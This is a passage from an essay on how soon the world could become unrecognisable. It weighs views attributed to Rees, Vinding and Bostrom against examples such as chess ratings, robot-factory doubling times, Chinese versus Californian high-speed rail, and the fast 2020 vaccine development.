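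Rees also thinks that humans could change drastically "within a few centuries", through drugs, genetic modification or perhaps brain implants. He meant this as a fast forecast, though people sometimes cite it as a slow one. He was warning planners who assume that people like us will be guarding today's nuclear waste in ten thousand years. He expects the next century to be drastically different in any case. He puts the boundary between the near and far future less than a century away, and the end of recognisable humanity some centuries after that.

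A few centuries is a reasonable guess if people change mainly through their genes. If parents alter embryos once per generation, and a generation takes 25 to 30 years, ten rounds take 250 to 300 years. Implants and drugs could change adults much sooner because they don't require a new generation, though medical testing would delay them.

### Limits to what intelligence can add

Greater intelligence may also bring smaller gains than people expect. Vinding gives the example of chess, where a human beginner has an Elo rating of about 300 and the highest rating a person has reached is 2882, more than 2,500 points higher. By one estimate, perfect play would rate around 3600, only about 700 points above that record. Skilled people may therefore be closer to the best possible performance than to a beginner's.

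Vinding also argues that some transitions happen only once. Humans went from having no science to having theories that explain most of what they see around them, and from no lasting technology to a worldwide economy. Later improvements, however large, may never make as much difference as those transitions did.

But chess is a poor guide to how much engineering can still improve. Its rules are fixed, and perfect players would probably draw nearly every game, which limits how high a rating can go. In engineering, there is a working example of something far beyond what we can build: some organisms copy themselves using sunlight and simple chemicals, and no factory comes close to doing this. The argument about unrepeatable transitions is better, but it concerns how future changes would compare with all those in history. A change smaller than the invention of science could still make our world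 unrecognisable.

### Building faster

If limited intelligence holds progress back, removing that limit should shorten many of the delays. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brainpower is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. He didn't know whether human-level AI would take decades or centuries, but he expected superintelligence to follow soon after and then quickly develop other technologies, including self-replicating space probes.

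People who expect long delays can answer, much as Max More did, that machines would still have to work in a physical world full of people. The most direct reply is that AI could control robots, and robots could build more robots. Clarke described an extreme version, a "replicator" that could make any object. The first replicator might cost trillions and take centuries to develop, but the second would cost nothing, because the first would mainly be used to make others.

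Real robot factories would need mines, power and parts to multiply, so theَ important question is how long they would take to double. A million general-purpose robots would become a billion in ten years if their number doubled every year, in thirty years (about a generation) if it doubled every three years, and in a century if it doubled every ten. No country has yet built a robot industry that runs without people, so nobody has measured this doubling time.

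Countries differ greatly in how quickly they build. China opened its first 350-kilometre-an-hour railway in 2008 and had more than 45,000 kilometres of high-speed line by the end of 2024. Californians voted to fund a high-speed line the same year China's first one opened, and it still has not opened to passengers. Both places had access to much the same technology, but California's delay came largely from land purchases, lawsuits and shortages of money. The two cases support both sides, since they show that infrastructure can change within twenty years and that a rich society can fail to change it.

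Emergencies shorten other delays as well. In 2020 companies took eleven months to go from the genetic sequence of a new coronavirus to an authorised vaccine. They ran several stages at once and prepared factories before they knew the results. The virus was also spreading so quickly that their trials soon had enough cases to compare. Rivalry between countries might create similar pressure to use AI quickly, but it would not shorten a trial that must follow people for thirty years.

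### A changed world with old buildings in it

Even if some delays can't be shortened, they may not determine when the far future begins. A world can become unrecognisable while its slowest parts stay the same. The American woman who slept from 1870 to 1950 would have been lost when she woke, even though she would have found the same Constitution, the same language and many of the same houses.

How people earn a living, fight wars, learn and spend their evenings can change without new buildings or longer lives. Suppose AI and robots do nearly all paid work by 2055. A family in London might still live in a house from 1890, under a king, and expect to die in their nineties. Knowing this would not have helped someone in 2026 forecast what the parents did all day, where their income came from or who made the decisions that affected them.

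Defenders of the longer timescale can reply that these changes affect only people's circumstances. People in that house would still fall in love, quarrel, grow old and mourn their parents, much as their ancestors did in 1890. If the far future begins only when those things change, Rees's guess of a few centuries remains reasonable and could even be too short.
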